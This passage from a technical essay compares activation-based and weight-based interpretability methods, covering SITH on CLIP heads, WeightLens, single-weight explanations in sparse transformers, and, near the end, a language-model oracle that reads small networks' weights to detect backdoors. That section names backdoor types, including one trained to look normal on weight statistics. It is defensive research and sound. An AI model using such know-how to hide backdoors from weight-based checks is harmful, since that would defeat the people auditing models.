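Each part reads how far a token points along $u_i$, multiplies the result by the singular value $\sigma_i$ and writes it along $v_i$. Consider a head that works on tokens of two numbers, with these parts:

| Part | Reads along | Strength | Writes along |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 3 | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.5 | (1, 0) |

For the token (2, 1), the first part adds 3 × 2 = 6 along (0, 1) and the second adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 along (1, 0), so the output is (0.5, 6) before attention scales it. Each head in CLIP's ViT-L/14 model has 64 such parts.

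SITH then maps each writing direction into the space shared by pictures and text and looks for words that describe it. Gentile and colleagues subtract the average vector of the pictures in CC12M, a large collection of captioned pictures, to correct for a known offset between pictures and text in that space. This step requires a picture collection, although they call the method data-free and it does avoid recording what each head does on each picture.

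The simplest way to name a direction is to list the most similar concepts, but such a list can be redundant. Suppose a direction is 0.8 parts "red" and 0.6 parts "apple", and "scarlet" is nearly the same as "red". The direction's similarity is 0.8 to "red", 0.77 to "scarlet" and 0.6 to "apple", so a list of the top two would omit "apple". Matching pursuit picks "red" first and subtracts its contribution, then picks "apple" because the remainder points towards it.

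SITH uses a variant called COMP, which adds a bonus for candidates that resemble the concepts already chosen. The bonus is $\lambda$ times the average similarity to those concepts, with $\lambda$ set to 0.3 in most experiments. In the example, "apple" still scores higher than "scarlet", 0.6 to 0.29. But if the direction were 0.98 parts "red" and 0.2 parts "apple", "scarlet" would score higher, 0.29 to 0.2, and the explanation would seem more coherent than the direction is.

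The concepts come from ConceptNet, a database of 1.35 million entries. With five concepts per direction, the strongest direction of one last-layer head gets "pink red", "red telephone", "red and white factors", "scarlet reds" and "red background". The strongest direction of another head is about winter. Some descriptions are less coherent. In a head mostly about materials, one direction gets "comforting drink", "paramount titles", "steel wines" and "stainless iron".

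Each part also reverses its output when the amount it reads changes sign. In the two-number example, the first part writes 6 along (0, 1) for the token (2, 1) and −6 for the token (−2, 1). COMP allows only positive amounts of each concept, so its description of a "red" direction leaves out what the head writes when the amount is negative.

### Fidelity, coherence and a check against pictures

Gentile and colleagues measure fidelity by the cosine similarity between a direction and its reconstruction from the chosen concepts. For coherence, they ask a language model to rate each set of concepts from 1 to 5. Listing the concepts most similar to the direction gave coherent sets but poor reconstructions, even with 50 concepts. Ordinary matching pursuit reconstructed the directions well but gave less coherent sets, and COMP fell between the two. COMP's sets were more coherent than those from ordinary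 matching pursuit partly because COMP is designed to favor concepts that are similar to each other.

None of the methods reconstructed every direction perfectly, but replacing all the writing directions in the last layer with their reconstructions hardly changed CLIP's accuracy on four datasets. Fidelity and coherence were both lower in earlier layers, where the features are simpler than most of ConceptNet's entries and the final matrix indicates meaning less reliably.

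The researchers also retrieved the CC12M pictures most similar to each direction and had a vision-language model judge whether they fitted the description. SITH's descriptions fitted better than TextSpan's, even when TextSpan also used ConceptNet. But TextSpan describes a whole head, and a head that handles many colours will fit a set of red pictures less closely than a direction for red does. The two methods agree on the general role of many heads, such as colours or locations. This agreement is reassuring because TextSpan works from recorded outputs and SITH works from weights.

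### Editing CLIP with each description

A better test of the descriptions is to remove heads or directions chosen by their descriptions and measure the effect. Gentile and colleagues did this on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on backgrounds that don't match their habitats, where a classifier that relies on the background does badly. For SITH, a language model rated how strongly each of the 4,096 directions in the last four layers related to backgrounds or locations, and they zeroed the singular values of directions rated 3 or more out of 5. For TextSpan, they zeroed whole heads.

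| Version of CLIP | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Random directions removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Heads removed using TextSpan | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Directions removed using SITH | 82.7% | 70.6% |

Both edits work, and the random control shows that removing directions doesn't help by itself. The activation-based edit achieves about nine-tenths of the improvement of the weight-based one. Part of the difference may arise because the weight-based edit removes single directions instead of whole heads, which would be an advantage of finer edits rather than of using weights. Both edits required someone to know beforehand that the background was the problem.

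Two other edits had smaller effects. Gentile and colleagues tried to raise accuracy on particular tasks by strengthening directions related to the class names and weakening the rest. Accuracy rose by 1.0 point on flowers, 0.8 on textures and 0.3 on aircraft. They also suppressed directions related to violence, nudity and similar content, then tested whether an unsafe query would retrieve the matching safe item among the first ten results. The rate rose only from 29.3 to 29.5 per cent for unsafe text and from 38.9 to 40.4 per cent for unsafe pictures. Safe-CLIP, a model trained for this purpose, reached 46.3 and 62.3 per cent. The directions with unsafe names therefore seem to account for little of how CLIP handles unsafe content.

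Weights are especially convenient for finding what fine-tuning changed, because the original weights can be subtracted from the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning on a flower dataset hardly moved the heads' original directions, and the strongest directions in the difference got names such as "alpine flowers" and "camelia flower". Finding these directions required no probe pictures, apart from the average used to name them.

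### What the weights leave open

In the two-number head, the first part is six times as strong as the second. If every token in real pictures were close to (0, 1), however, the first part would write almost nothing and nearly all of the output would come from the second, but a ranking by singular value would still place the first part higher. Which directions matter depends on the inputs that occur, which is probably why Chen, Li and Peng found CLIP's important features more reliably when they combined weights with joint activity.

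Attention also scales the result. If the class token gives the token (2, 1) an attention weight of 0.1, the head adds (0.05, 0.6) instead of (0.5, 6). That weight comes from comparing pairs of tokens and depends on every other token in the image. Gentile and colleagues leave the dense networks and the matrices that control the attention weight to future work. That leaves the value and output matrices, which hold only about a sixth of the weights in a standard transformer block.

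Non-linear units add a difficulty of their own, because the same weights can implement different rules on different inputs. Take the unit

$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{wheels}+\text{windows}-1.5)$$

Suppose a unit gives equal weight to wheels and windows, and turns on only when both are present if each feature has strength 0 or 1. If wheels sometimes reach a strength of 2, wheels alone will turn it on. Someone who reads only the weights can't tell whether the unit detects vehicles with windows or anything with large wheels. The size of a single weight is also limited in what it can mean, because units can be rescaled or reordered without changing the network's answers.

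### Where weights and recordings diverge in language models

*Circuit Insights* measures how often weights are enough to explain a feature, using three language models whose dense networks have transcoders. Its method, WeightLens, finds words with unusually strong weight connections to a feature, either directly or through features in earlier layers. It then runs each word by itself through the model and keeps only those that activate the feature. This check needs no collection of text, but it does record activations.

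WeightLens produced descriptions for 58.8 per cent of the features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7 per cent in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4 per cent in Llama-3.2-1B. For features that respond to particular words, these descriptions were at least as good as activation-based ones at specifying what would activate the feature, but worse at covering everything it responds to. For features that WeightLens could not describe, activation-based descriptions also tended to be poor.

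For a late feature in Gemma that responds to the word "all", the weights partly matched a recording of the model processing "The team completed all". The feature's strongest links from earlier features appeared in both. But the words that the weights linked to it most strongly were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activated it. In the recording, the word "all" itself contributed most.

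Another feature responds to Python plotting code. Its weights link it strongly to an earlier feature for "plots" and "plotted", which makes sense, yet neither word on its own activates it. Finding out whether the model uses this link requires recording the feature's activations on real code.

### Explaining single weights in sparse language models

Superposition makes single weights hard to interpret, so some researchers train language models in which about 98 or 99 per cent of the weights are zero, hoping that the remaining ones are easier to understand. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether they are, one weight at a time, in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*.

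They set a weight to zero and find the places in a text collection where the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes short programs that try to specify those places, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". To score a program $f$, they keep the weight at zero except where $f$ applies and compute

$$\text{recovery}=1-\frac{L_f-L_0}{L_{\varnothing}-L_0}$$

Here $L_0$ is the normal loss, $L_{\varnothing}$ is the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ is the loss with the weight restored only where $f$ applies. Repeating the calculation with the weight restored only where $f$ does not apply gives the inverse. A good program has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0.

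For example, suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3440. Restoring the weight only where the program applies lowers the loss to 2.3405, so the recovery is 0.875. Restoring it only where the program doesn't apply lowers the loss to 2.3436, so the inverse is 0.1. The score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse, here 0.875, and a weight counts as interpretable if it scores at least 0.75. The program must apply to no more than half of the text.

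| Model | Same text | New text | Reliable over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only non-zero weights. On the strictest test, most weights in the sparse models still have no short explanation, but the share that do is much higher than in the dense models. The two models trained on simple stories have the same architecture, so the gap between their rates, 9.6 and 1.5 per cent, is the most informative comparison. Using a different language model to write the programs changed some rates by up to 30 percentage points, so the exact rates are less certain, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

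This study also makes the two approaches more alike, because it explains weights by their effects on recorded text and so depends on the probe dataset too. Weights do add detail that activations hide. One unit in the sparse story model looks like a detector for speech verbs such as "whispered" and "said". Some of its input weights raise its activation for those verbs, while others lower it for "thought" and "believed", but the activation shows only the sum of these effects.

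### Looking for backdoors in the weights

Kabra and colleagues trained a language model with three billion parameters to read another network's weights and answer questions about that network, such as whether it has learned a shortcut for a specific input. The networks it reads are transformers with about 2,000 parameters that sort sequences of four tokens into ten classes. They trained it on networks with harmless abnormalities, such as dead units or enlarged weights, but no backdoors.

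They then tested it on 100 new networks, half of them with a backdoor. When the trigger was always the first token, the area under the ROC curve was 0.93 (guessing gives 0.5). At a setting that caught 94 per cent of the backdoored networks, it also flagged 20 per cent of the clean ones. If one network in 100 had a backdoor, only about one in 22 flagged networks would be backdoored.

In a second test that mixed four kinds of backdoor, the overall result fell to 0.81. The table compares the oracle with a fixed formula based on the size and structure of the value and output matrices.

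| Backdoor | Oracle | Fixed formula |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger at the first position | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Trained to look normal on common weight statistics | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Weakly trained, with a faint trace in the weights | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Trigger at the last position | 0.74 | 0.52 |

The formula does slightly better than the oracle on the kind of backdoor it suits but fails on two of the other three, while the oracle stays well above chance on all four. The 50 backdoored networks are divided among the four kinds, so each row covers only about a dozen networks and small differences are weak evidence.

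The oracle doesn't need the trigger, which answers the original objection to activations, at least for networks of this size. Activation clustering, by contrast, needed the poisoned training pictures. The oracle recognises weight patterns that tend to accompany a backdoor, but it doesn't identify the trigger. Kabra and colleagues describe scaling up to realistic networks as the main open problem. ResNet-50's last layer alone has about a thousand times as many weights as one of their test networks.

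The experiments with sparse weights and the oracle were done on language models or small networks that process tokens like text. They do not show that anyone could explain single weights in a current image classifier, or detect a backdoor in one from its weights alone.

### Activations and weights compared

| | Analysis of activations | Analysis of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Probe inputs that resemble the cases of interest | None to decompose a matrix. SITH also needs an average picture vector and a list of concepts, and the test of single weights needs a text collection |
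| Access needed | Permission to run the network and record its internal outputs | A copy of the weights, but not the original training data |
| Computing cost | One run per probe input, plus storage. For Gemma-2-2B, recording 24 million tokens took about five GPU-hours | One decomposition per head for SITH, plus the search for concepts. Testing weights one by one takes repeated runs for each weight |
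| Coverage of rare behaviour | None if no probe input triggers it, and little if very few do | The weights contain it, but a researcher may not recognise it. The backdoor detector works only on tiny networks so far |
| Link to actual decisions | Shows what the network computed on real inputs. Ablation is necessary to show that the answer depended on it | Shows what the network could compute. Real inputs are necessary to show that it happens, and ablation to show that it matters |
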